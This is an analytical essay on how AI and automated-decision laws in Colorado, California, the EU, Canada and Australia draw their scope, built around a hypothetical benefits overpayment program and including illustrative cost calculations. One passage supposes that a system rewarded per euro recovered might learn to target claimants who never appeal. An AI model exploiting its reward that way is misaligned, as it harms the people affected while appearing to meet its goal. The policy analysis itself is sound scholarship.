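The benefits agency's four programs all process personal data and produce a flag, so all four meet the basic definition of ADMT. The legislature listed 14 technologies that are not ADMT, such as firewalls, spell-checkers, calculators and databases, to keep the definition from covering every piece of office software. Thirteen of these exemptions are unconditional. The other exempts spreadsheets, but only if a person has to analyse them and they use no machine learning, large language model or other foundation model (also called a general-purpose model).

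This is a technique test inside a function test. In the benefits example, suppose the agency types its staff's rules into a spreadsheet, which writes "check" beside anyone with four late reports, and an investigator reads the list before acting. The spreadsheet would be exempt because it requires human analysis and contains no machine learning. If the agency ran the same rules as a standalone program, the program would be ADMT.

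Suppose the agency replaces the rules with the regression. The formula fits in one spreadsheet cell, and the spreadsheet flags the same people as before. It is unclear whether the spreadsheet "uses" machine learning. In Kaminski's terms, the agency used machine learning when it fitted the weights, and the spreadsheet contains only the resulting model. A court could decide that applying such a model counts as use, which seems the more natural reading, but the act doesn't define the term. As with copied thresholds under the EU's definition, the answer depends on where the numbers came from.

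Colorado's 2024 act instead exempted spreadsheets, calculators and databases unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The state therefore moved from a test based on technique, with a functional exception for spreadsheets, to a test based on function, with a technical exception. California's privacy regulations kept a functional condition, exempting spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making.

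The functional condition suits the rest of the law better. If a housing office ranks applicants by adding up points in a spreadsheet, one wrong cell reference can do a lot of damage, yet under Colorado's wording the office owes the applicants nothing as long as somebody analyses the result. The legislature seems to have wanted to reassure people that the law would not cover ordinary office work. It wrote the exemption twice. The second version is in the list of things that are not consequential decisions, which is an odd place for a spreadsheet, and it requires "manual human analysis" instead of "human analysis".

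### Which decisions count

Colorado's act defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Decisions about prices and other terms also count if they are likely to limit or effectively deny access. California's regulations leave out insurance and public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*) and cover only the provision or denial of a service. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado's act has no exemption for small organizations and also applies to nonprofits.

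Public benefits are on Colorado's list, but it is unclear whether the act covers the benefits software. The act binds any "person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a company better than a state agency. Even if the agency qualifies, it could argue that sending a claim to an investigator is only "administrative routing", which the act excludes as low-stakes. That argument is weak if a flag regularly leads to lower payments, because the exclusion does not cover routing that materially influences eligibility.

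A stronger argument for the agency is that the act also excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The example's software looks for overpayments. Some of these are fraud, but many come from late or mistaken reports, and the software can't tell them apart. An agency that calls the whole program fraud prevention may escape all the duties. A claimant could reply that most of the program's work is correcting errors. The text after the exclusion also refers to controls "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether that condition applies to everything before it or only to the last item.

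The US government's memo M-25-21 presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, whereas Colorado's legislators decided that people who fight fraud should have more freedom. Function tests can therefore give opposite results for the same use, just as technique tests do for regression. But everyone can see what the disagreement over fraud detection is about, and a voter can object to Colorado's decision without knowing what a regression is.

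### How much the output has to matter

Under Colorado's act, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in making it and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. *De minimis* means too small to matter. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The act leaves the details to the attorney general, whose office published draft rules in August 2026 and offered the public a choice between two standards.

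Under the first standard, according to the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026), a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor. The second standard also considers whether the decision-maker analysed other information, whether the output played a significantly smaller role than that information, and whether the person had the knowledge and authority to decide differently. Byte Back expects companies to find it easier to stay outside the act under the second standard.

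That seems right, and the second standard also stretches the text. A factor can easily be too big to ignore but too small to be substantial, and the second standard leaves out such factors even though the legislature's wording covers them.

Industry groups wanted the higher bar. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, supported a strengthened version of the second standard and asked the state to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. The benefits software sorts cases this way. If the state agreed, all four versions would fall outside the act whenever an investigator opened the file, even though no investigator would have reviewed the people the software did not flag.

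The state revised its draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He welcomed the choice of the second standard but objected to the draft's presumption of material influence whenever the output is about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision is "consistent with" it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also applies when a trained reviewer reaches the same answer independently.

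The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Imagine that the software flags 20 claims in every 100, and that a stubborn investigator glances at the flags, ignores them, and picks 20 claims by her own methods. Even if her choices had no connection with the software's, the two would agree on about 68 claims out of 100:

both select: 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4
neither selects: 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64

If the system and the investigator are both any good at finding overpayments, they will agree more often, and the presumption will apply to the investigator more often. But the more demanding duties arise only when a decision goes against somebody. In the example, those duties would cover at most the four claimants whom both selected, and the agency can still rebut the presumption for them. Crenshaw himself lists the grounds for rebuttal that the draft accepts, including an independent review of substantial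 information and other evidence from the time of the decision. The agency has those records and the claimant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the agency produce them.

The Chamber also asked the state to confirm that tools applying "if-then" rules set by people are not covered ADMT, because they "exercise no discretion of their own". With this change, whether Colorado's law covers a system would again depend partly on its technique, and the hand-written version of the benefits software would not be covered. The August draft suggested that such tools would be covered. In one example in Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organisation gives house buyers grants towards their closing costs. Its software rejects an applicant whose income is above a fixed limit of $75,000, and an employee reviews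 the result. The applicant must still receive the full disclosure.

A fixed income limit needs little explanation, but the income figure checked against it may be wrong. The right to correct personal data is arguably most useful to someone rejected by a simple rule, because correcting one number can reverse the decision. If a neural network rejected the applicant, the same correction might not change the outcome.

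The same draft shows how a technology-neutral duty can be harder to meet with some techniques than with others. A deployer violates the draft's requirements if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. An agency could explain an outcome from the hand-written rules in one sentence, and one from the regression in perhaps two. With the neural network, it would need another method to extract the reasons and would have to be confident that they were the real ones. This gives the agency a reason to avoid neural networks, even though the draft never mentions them.

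### When a person makes the final decision

An obvious way for an organisation to escape a function test is to say that the software only advises and a person decides. This is easy to arrange, often partly true, and very hard for an outsider to check. How well it works depends on how much the software must influence a decision before the law applies.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. The right applies whatever technique a system uses, since applying hand-written rules by computer is automated processing too. An agency's best argument that the right doesn't apply rests on the word "solely". If an investigator reads the file before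 writing to the claimant, the agency can say that the decision wasn't based solely on automated processing.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data-protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

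In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and the company described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost every instance when the applicant's score was low.

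The Court worried that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would leave a gap, because SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation and the bank did not know how the score worked, so it could not give one. La Quadrature du Net uses similar reasoning to argue that the French benefits score is itself a decision, and the high inspection rate at the top of the list supports its argument. But the French fund both calculates the score and acts on it, so the gap is smaller. A court would also have to find that being inspected affects a family about as seriously as being denied a loan.

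California's privacy regulations apply to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from the same day as Colorado's act. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which is slightly looser than the GDPR's "solely". But Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business substantially replaces human judgment only if it uses the output to decide without human involvement, so the test is close to the GDPR's. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

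A private company that copied the agency's software could pass this test by training its investigators and telling them in writing that they may disagree. It would then have no obligations under the ADMT rules, whichever of the four versions it used. The rules don't cover the agency itself because it isn't a business. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's and asked the state to raise it. New York City's hiring law also has a high threshold, and few employers have published the audits it requires.

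California's test is weak because two of its three parts concern what a reviewer knows and is allowed to do, which an organisation can prove with a training certificate and a job description. The remaining part, whether the reviewer really analysed the information, is the one that matters, but it leaves the least evidence. Investigators who nearly always follow the software may not be analysing the information, but their record would look the same if the software were very accurate. The agency could check by hiding the score from investigators for a random sample of claims and seeing whether their decisions change, but none of these laws requires it to.

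### Lower thresholds and graded duties

California's SB 947 restricts how employers use automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss workers. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 1 October, a year after he vetoed a broader bill. It becomes operative on 1 July 2027. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the version that reached Newsom bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. It also requires employers who rely primarily on one to arrange a human review and give the worker a notice and access to data.

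The June version of the bill described the review in more detail. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a reviewer had to investigate independently, and the employer could not use the output if the reviewer failed to corroborate it. This addresses nominal review better than a ban on sole reliance, because an employer can avoid the ban by having a manager sign off, but under the June version the manager would also have to investigate. An employer can still claim that the output was only one consideration among several, so the dispute would then be over whether it relied "primarily" on the output.

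SB 947 protects workers, so it would not help the claimants in the benefits example, but it could help the agency's investigators because the June text included public employers. If the agency's software also flagged investigators for clearing too few cases, the agency would need an independent investigation before dismissing any of them mainly on that basis.

The bill's history also shows that one word in a scope clause can change which systems a law covers. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) quotes the bill's early definition of an automated decision system. It covers any "computational process" and names techniques such as machine learning and statistics only after the word "including". That word makes the techniques examples, so the definition covers hand-written rules too. An older California law, which requires an inventory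 of the state's own high-risk systems, omits that word. It covers a computational process "derived from" machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so its list is a technique test and probably leaves out hand-written rules.

Australia's rule has a low threshold and imposes a light duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision. The government's explanatory memorandum gives "computer program" a broad meaning that includes pre-programmed rules as well as machine learning. The rule would cover all four versions of the benefits software if a flag is connected closely enough to the later decision about payments, which seems likely.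 The agency would then have to add a few sentences to its privacy policy, but it wouldn't have to write to any claimant.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further, though it binds only the federal government. It applies to technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers, and it covers assessments that feed into a decision as well as the decision itself. A system is therefore covered whether or not an official signs the decision, and all four versions fall under the directive.

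Canadian officials' obligations under the directive depend on a questionnaire that scores a system's possible impact and places it at one of four levels. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, while a person must make the final decision at the upper two. One question is whether the process will be difficult to interpret or explain, so a neural network can score higher than a rule-based system that does the same job. Technique therefore affects how much oversight a system gets but can't exempt it from the directive, which seems a sensible role for technique.

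The table assumes that an investigator reads each flagged file before acting.

| Law | How far the output must influence the decision | Main consequence | Is the benefits software covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sole basis, or a score on which others draw strongly | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions | Probably not, unless investigators almost always follow it |
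| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | No |
| California SB 947 | Sole basis, or primary basis | A ban, or a human review | No, but covers its use on staff |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | More than a de minimis factor, and affects the outcome | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Possibly, if the fraud exclusion does not apply |
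| Australian Privacy Act | Substantially and directly related to the decision | A statement in the privacy policy | Probably |
| Canadian directive | Assists or replaces human judgment | An impact assessment and graded duties | Yes, for a federal agency |

The four versions get the same answer in every row, except that the answer for spreadsheets in Colorado is uncertain. Legislators also tend to pair a low threshold with a light duty. Australia's law covers a great deal but requires very little, while the GDPR takes the opposite approach and grants a strong right that rarely applies. Canada avoids the choice by first deciding who is covered and then adjusting the duty.

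### Human review as a remedy

Colorado's main way of handling the claim that "a person decides" is to make human review a duty, rather than a test of whether the law applies. A person harmed by a decision the law covers can demand a review. In California, by contrast, having a suitable reviewer can mean that the ADMT rules don't apply at all.

The act defines *meaningful human review* by setting requirements for the reviewer. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, must be trained, and must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. They must have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. They must also be someone who "does not default to the system output", which depends on how they behave and can't be met by a job description.

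Payslips and bank statements would be the primary evidence for a claimant whose payments have been cut. A reviewer who only checked that 0.45 was above 0.4 would not have carried out a meaningful review. The August draft would also have barred reviewers from using ADMT to help with the review and required them to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible.

Deployers have to offer the remedy only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only if the claimant asks. It also does not fully replace a good scope clause, because a deployer that convinces itself its software had no material influence will not send the notice telling people they can ask. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the office must usually first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation. EPIC and two other consumer groups urged the state to strengthen the rules at the October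 stage.

Crenshaw fairly points out that a company may not bother to pay for a careful human decision beforehand if the law gives it no credit for one. But the draft does give some credit, since evidence of independent judgment can rebut the presumption. The August examples suggest how strict the state wanted the standard to be. In one of them, two people review a software recommendation against promoting an engineer, and the employer still owes her a disclosure.

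### The second gate in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies its function test only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, which requires the software to make inferences. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

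The entries are narrower than the area names suggest. Employment, for instance, includes software for filtering job applications and for deciding on promotion or dismissal. The entry on public assistance covers systems that authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Software that looks for overpayments fits this fairly well, as its purpose is to find benefits that the agency can reclaim. The agency might answer that the software only selects files and that officials evaluate eligibility. A neighbouring entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, but the entry on benefits does not, so the agency can't rely on a fraud exception, which would be its easiest way to avoid the obligations in Colorado.

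Article 6(3) provides other ways out. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act accepts this where the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming letters by type
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished report
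- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- it prepares for an assessment, for example by translating a claimant's documents

The agency would probably choose the last one and argue that its score only prepares for an investigator's assessment. That argument would fail, because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The GDPR defines *profiling* as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A score for how likely a particular person is to have been overpaid is hard to describe as anything but profiling.

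The rule on profiling is the Act's best protection against the claim that a person makes the decision. A system that scores individuals for a listed use is high-risk regardless of how much attention the investigator paid, and the legal requirements for it include human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output.

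The hand-written rules arguably profile claimants too, since the GDPR's definition of profiling covers any automated processing. But they have already failed the first test, so nobody will apply the second to them. The regression reaches the second test only if a court rejects banks' preferred reading of the Commission's guidelines. The neural network reaches it easily, as would an AI agent whose provider had built it to assess benefits. An agent with no stated purpose is harder to classify, as is the general chatbot that Colorado exempts under certain conditions.

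A provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exception assesses its own system and must document its reasons before selling it, so a regulator may not see those reasons until years later. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, a European claimant who wants to challenge a score has to rely mainly on the GDPR and show that the investigator had little influence on the decision.

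## The arguments for each kind of test

Colorado dropped the requirement that a system must infer, while the EU kept it as a condition a system must meet before the list of high-risk uses applies. Many of the arguments for either choice date from 2021 to 2023, when think tanks, campaigners and academics were trying to influence the EU's definition of AI. They often failed to address each other's points, because some wanted the definition to match what computer scientists mean by AI and others wanted it to match the systems that hurt people.

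### Schuett's grades

Schuett derives four of his six requirements for a legal definition from legal principles and the other two from good legislative practice. He then grades four ways a law could define its scope: by the term "AI" itself, by a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, by an application such as facial recognition, or by a capability such as moving physical objects.

| Requirement | Origin | "AI" | Approach | Application | Capability |
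|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Proportionality | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Understandable | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Easy to apply | Good legislative practice | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
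| Flexible | Good legislative practice | Passes | Unknown | Debatable | Passes |

Schuett objects to the term "AI" because it lumps together systems with very different risks. Definitions that compare software with human intelligence rely on a concept that experts still dispute. Definitions based on achieving goals cover game-playing programs, which need no oversight, and can miss a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals. Some lawyers reply that courts work with vague words all the time. Schuett answers that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that judges would have to solve the problem the legislature had avoided.

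He also had to explain why the EU's 2021 draft used the term anyway. He called the term an "empty shell", since the annexes of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the draft regulated. That was a fair description of the draft, but it fits the final Act less well, because the annex of techniques is gone and lawyers now argue over the word "infers" in the definition itself.

Schuett would start from a risk and name its causes, preferably by combining categories. His example is a law on facial recognition for law enforcement "based on supervised learning" (learning from examples labelled with the right answer). Each added condition exempts some harmless systems but also some harmful ones, such as a police face-matching system built by another method. Failing to cover harmful systems is the only failure he finds in all four columns.

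Some of his grades look generous. He thinks it is easy to establish which technical approach a system uses, but the European dispute over logistic regression suggests otherwise. The same difficulty arises in his own example, where he suggests that a recruiting system using a "simple statistical approach" poses less risk than one using supervised learning. A logistic regression fitted to past hiring decisions fits both descriptions.

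### Why every scope clause is a proxy

A perfect scope clause would cover every system that would do harm without oversight, and no others. Nobody can identify all those systems in advance, so lawmakers base the clause on a *proxy*, an observable feature that tends to go with harm.

A system's expected harm depends roughly on how likely it is to go wrong, how many people it affects and how badly a mistake hurts each of them. Technique is evidence about the likelihood of mistakes, and function is mostly evidence about how much they hurt. A neural network that plays chess can blunder constantly without injuring anyone, while a hand-written benefits rule may rarely fail but still leave a family without rent money when it does. An impact test is meant to combine all three factors, but the estimate often has to come from the organisation running the software, which has a reason to keep it low.

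Schuett quotes the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, who argue that the law needs rules against unsafe driving and need not decide whether a car is a robot. The comparison slightly overstates the case for a function test. Police can see bad driving as it happens, but a claimant may never learn that software flagged their claim. A law on decision software has to impose many of its duties before anyone has seen a mistake, so lawmakers must guess which systems will make mistakes.

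### What a badly placed line costs

The two ways of guessing wrong have different costs, and a simple formula adds them up:

cost of a scope clause = (harmless systems covered × compliance cost) + (harmful systems missed × expected harm)

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 1,000 programs that help decide about jobs, credit or benefits. People wrote the rules for 700 of them, and the other 300 learned from data. Without oversight, 35 of the rule-based programs (5 percent) and 60 of the learned ones (20 percent) would do serious harm. Compliance costs €20,000 per program, and oversight prevents all the harm in the programs it covers.

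| Scope clause | Harmless covered | Harmful missed | Cost if each harmful program does €200,000 of damage | Cost at €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function test alone | 905 | 0 | €18.1 million | €18.1 million |
| Function test plus technique test | 240 | 35 | €11.8 million | €22.3 million |
| No law | 0 | 95 | €19.0 million | €47.5 million |

Adding the technique test saves money when a harmful program does €200,000 of damage and wastes it at €500,000. The switch comes where the cost of covering the 665 harmless rule-based programs equals the damage from the 35 harmful ones:

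665 × €20,000 = 35 × €380,000

So the rule-based programs are worth covering if a harmful one does more than 19 times as much damage as compliance costs. The decision depends on how common harm is among these programs, how severe it is, and how much compliance costs. Learned programs are four times as likely to be harmful in this example, but that alone doesn't settle whether to exempt rule-based ones, and neither would a few terrible stories about simple software.

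Estimates of that last figure for the EU's draft differed widely. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) put the cost at up to €400,000 for a company that had to build a quality management system from scratch. It was written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted a narrower law. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wanted a broad definition, recalls in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025) that she and Meeri Haataja published an estimate of roughly €80,000 to €200,000 per company. If every company had one such program, the break-even point for covering simple software would be between about €1.5 million and €7.6 million of damage.

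The formula also gives equal weight to a euro spent on paperwork and a euro taken from a benefit claimant. A legislature might reasonably give more weight to the claimant's loss.

### The case for asking about technique

When a hand-written rule wrongs somebody, an official can find the line of code and change it, but a neural network has no such line. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that AI presents "novel and serious" risks because people can't tell why a system produced a result and often don't know that anyone used it. The committee also warned that harm can spread very fast and at huge scale, and called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

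Only part of that argument concerns technique. Hand-written rules can also process a million claims overnight, and claimants may know just as little about them. Andrea Renda and Alex Engler made a similar reply about opacity in *What's in a name?*, a 2023 explainer for the think tank CEPS that shares its title with Winters's paper. They argue that a linear regression is as opaque to the affected person as a neural network unless somebody discloses and explains it. SCHUFA's secret credit score is a good example. But a court can order a company to reveal a formula, and for a small regression that solves most of the problem. Disclosing every weight of a large network would not help the customer understand it.

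Learned systems can also behave in ways that nobody specified. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, argues that larger models show abilities their developers never programmed, so their risks depend partly on their size and design and can't be inferred from their intended use. Schuett points to reinforcement learning, where a system may exploit loopholes in how its designers define the reward. If the benefits agency rewarded a system for each euro recovered, the system might learn to pick claimants who never appeal, whether or not they owed anything.

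This is a strong reason to test large models and reward-driven systems, but a weak reason to single out every system that learns. A 17-variable regression can be biased or badly fitted, but it won't acquire an ability its authors hadn't thought of. The behavior of a few thousand interacting hand-written rules might well be harder to predict than the regression's.

Some systems keep learning after release, and developers often retrain or replace the model in others, so a test from January may be poor evidence of how a system behaves in June. People edit hand-written rules too, but another person can read each change.

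The most practical argument for a technique-based test is that some duties only make sense for systems that learn from data. Barczentewicz and Mueller list the EU draft's requirements for high-risk systems, which included training, validation and testing data that was complete, error-free and representative. An agency with hand-written rules has no training data to check. For a learned system, the duty addresses a real danger, because a model reproduces the patterns in its examples. If investigators used to search some neighbourhoods harder than others, they found more overpayments there, and a model fitted to their files will direct them to the same neighbourhoods again. The French fund avoided this problem by choosing its 12,000 files at random.

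### Ordinary software and the fear of overreach

Barczentewicz and Mueller also gave five examples of basic tools that they thought the 2021 draft would treat as high-risk AI. One was an Excel macro that a school writes to check whether an applicant's postcode is in its catchment area. Another was a small firm's recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a legally required licence. The others were a bank's search tool for customer-service staff, a menu-driven chatbot on a government website, and a road-pricing system.

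Some of the examples are better than others. Helping a bank's staff find a caller's file doesn't decide anyone's access to credit, so it counts as high-risk only on a strained reading of the draft. The school's macro does help decide who gets a place. If somebody pastes the postcodes into the wrong column, children lose places they were entitled to. Their parents would want to know how it happened, but they would not need the school to run a risk management system throughout the macro's life. The example mainly shows that the duties were too heavy for the tool.

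*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) criticises definitions of AI more systematically, scoring them against seven premises. A definition should not name technologies that will become obsolete, should not favour parts of the market, and should use unambiguous and objective terms. It should also include every AI technique, exclude other computing, and exclude everything outside computing. The paper tests the last three premises on a set of examples and finds that the OECD's wording, even after the 2023 revision, could cover a thermostat or the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. None of the seven definitions it scores passes, and it judges at least five to pose a critical risk of overregulation. The EU text it scores is the 2021 proposal.

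The thermostat example is a fair criticism of the OECD's wording. But as a test of laws, the method assumes the answer to the main dispute, because it scores a definition by how well it matches the academic field of AI. A law could score perfectly while exempting every hand-written program that has wrongly cut someone's benefits. Bezerra and colleagues acknowledge that the US Algorithmic Accountability Act defines automated decision systems, not AI, but they still mark it down for including ordinary data processing, which its drafters meant to include. They usually propose a list of techniques found only in AI, which someone would have to keep up to date.

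Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation proposed a different remedy in *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* (2023). He argued that the Act should address only risks that non-AI software does not pose, and that these risks come from machine learning that people can't interpret. According to the Center's press release, the proposed definition would cover systems that use machine learning "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user".

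This definition comes closer to the real worry than the word "infers" does, but its wording doesn't capture it. The developer of a neural network can print out all its parameters, so they are not unknown to the provider in any ordinary sense. A bank that buys a credit score from a company like SCHUFA may not know the weights of even a very simple regression. Read literally, the definition depends on who has seen the numbers, but Grady is concerned with whether anybody can understand them.

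### The case for asking about function

Bryson argues that a person who is refused a loan deserves enough explanation to protect their rights, even if the lender built its system from "clockwork and hamsters". When a German official responsible for digital policy insisted to her that machine learning differs from regular computer science, she agreed but thought the difference irrelevant. She expects a company that uses a simple method to find it easy to defend itself in court, and she thinks simplicity should bring no other advantage.

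Access Now, a digital-rights group, made the same argument with AlgorithmWatch in *Protect people's rights, don't narrow down the scope of the AI Act!* (2021), when national governments were trying to narrow the definition. The two groups noted that European authorities already used rudimentary formulas to manage welfare payments and training for unemployed people, and they wanted the Act to cover every "highly consequential" automated system. Renda and Engler add that one wrong entry in a person's data can cause harm in even the most basic automated process, and that researchers have documented racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s. They concede that complex algorithms may make such problems more frequent or harder to fix.

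If equal harm deserves equal treatment, it is unclear why a law should cover only software. A clerk with a paper map can also put a child on the wrong side of a catchment boundary. Grady's version of technology neutrality would have the law put processes that use AI and those that don't on an equal footing. *AI or More?*, a 2021 post on the Oxford Law Blogs by Raimond Dufour and three co-authors, proposed dropping "AI" from the Act so that it would apply to all digital technology, with only the risk categories limiting its scope. Even that proposal kept the word "digital", so every function test in this debate contains a very broad technique test, usually "uses computation", which its defenders need to justify. The best justification is probably that a program repeats its mistake in every similar case, while clerks make different mistakes.

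Ojanen objects that Grady's proposal isn't neutral, because it would treat machine learning more strictly than other kinds of AI. He has a point, but the disagreement is partly about the word "neutral". Both camps call their own definition neutral, and the word means little unless they specify which two things the law should treat alike. The Center seems to have found some merit in the opposing view. In its 2023 principles for regulators, it asks them to define AI precisely but also warns that "many problems need to be solved regardless of whether they involve AI".

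### Choosing a technique to escape the law

A technique test gives organisations a reason to choose techniques it doesn't cover. According to the Hertie School, her university, Bryson warned in a 2022 essay for *Wired* that a badly drawn definition could push companies and governments to "the second-best system. Or third". Renda and Engler make similar predictions, as does Access Now.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency's neural network finds 300 overpayments a year, the hand-written rules would find 270, and each overpayment is worth €1,000. If complying with the law costs the agency €50,000 a year for the network and nothing for the rules, switching to the rules loses €30,000 a year in detected overpayments but saves €50,000. The agency ends up with worse software, and claimants gain no legal protection.

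A defender of technique tests could welcome the switch, because claimants now face rules that an official can explain in a sentence. A legislature might think that worth 30 missed overpayments. This reply is stronger than Renda and Engler allow, but it fails against another workaround they describe. A finished neural network is a long series of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so a programmer can write it out as step-by-step code. The result looks like a conventional program but is no easier to understand than the network, so a legislature that wants readable software would do better to require readability directly.

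Nobody in this exchange has counted how many organisations have switched, so the claim that they will is still a prediction. Organisations can also evade function tests by using reviewers who sign off on whatever the software recommends.

### Certainty and durability

Renda and Engler dispute the common view that technique tests are clear. Products often combine learned models with hand-written rules, and a provider might have to assess one part of a program and not another. Function tests can also be unclear. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), it soon got stuck on what the term covered. One city agency argued that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After eighteen months, the task force had gone from asking how the city should use such systems to asking which ones needed oversight.

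The law firm Linklaters, writing on the Commission's guidelines, suspects that the EU's vague definition of AI may not matter in practice, because the sophisticated technology needed for the highly regulated uses will often clearly be AI. That may be true of face recognition, but it is much less obvious for benefits and credit, where small regressions are widely used.

Renda and Engler also expect a broad definition to last longer. They argue that if a new method appears that doesn't "infer", amending the AI Act could take years. But the Act's history complicates their argument, because the 2021 proposal sorted systems by intended use and general-purpose models have no single intended use. When negotiators added rules for those models, with a compute threshold for the strictest rules, France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications and "not the technology as such".

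Ojanen, who analysed nine policy documents from the debate, concludes that this departure from neutrality made the Act more durable, because the Act would otherwise have missed the most important new systems. He judges any provision by whether it widens or narrows what the law can reach. The threshold widened the existing scope, whereas the inference requirement narrows it. People can therefore consistently support one and oppose the other, which explains much of the disagreement.

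### Giving each duty its own trigger

A law can give each duty its own scope clause, although the argument so far has assumed that one boundary must cover them all. Separate clauses make sense because duties protect people in different ways, as telling a claimant about a score and checking the data behind it do. Drafters can set each duty's scope by asking what must be true of a system for that duty to do any good.

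| Duty | Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that software contributed to a decision | Function | They need to know whatever the technique |
| Let them correct data and appeal | Function | A wrong income figure does damage in any program |
| Explain the main reasons | Function | Everyone needs reasons, though some techniques make them harder to give |
| Check the training data | Technique: fitted to data | Hand-written rules have none |
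| Test the model for behaviour nobody intended | Technique or capability | The danger grows with size, generality and learning from rewards |
| Monitor results after release | Function, with extra checks after retraining | Rules go out of date too |

Under this scheme, all four versions of the benefits software carry the duties of notice, appeal, explanation and monitoring. The regression and the neural network also need their training data checked. The neural network needs some testing for unintended behaviour, and the AI agent needs a great deal, much of which only the developer of the underlying model can do.

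The formula supports this if a legislature applies it to one duty at a time. In the invented country, the full package cost €13.3 million for the harmless rule-based programs and prevented €7 million of damage, or €200,000 per harmful program. Suppose that notice and appeal alone cost €1,000 per program and prevent a fifth of the damage. They would cost €665,000 for the harmless programs and prevent €1.4 million of damage, so the 700 programs are worth covering for notice and appeal but not for the full package. A training-data check would prevent no damage from these programs, so any money spent on it would be wasted.

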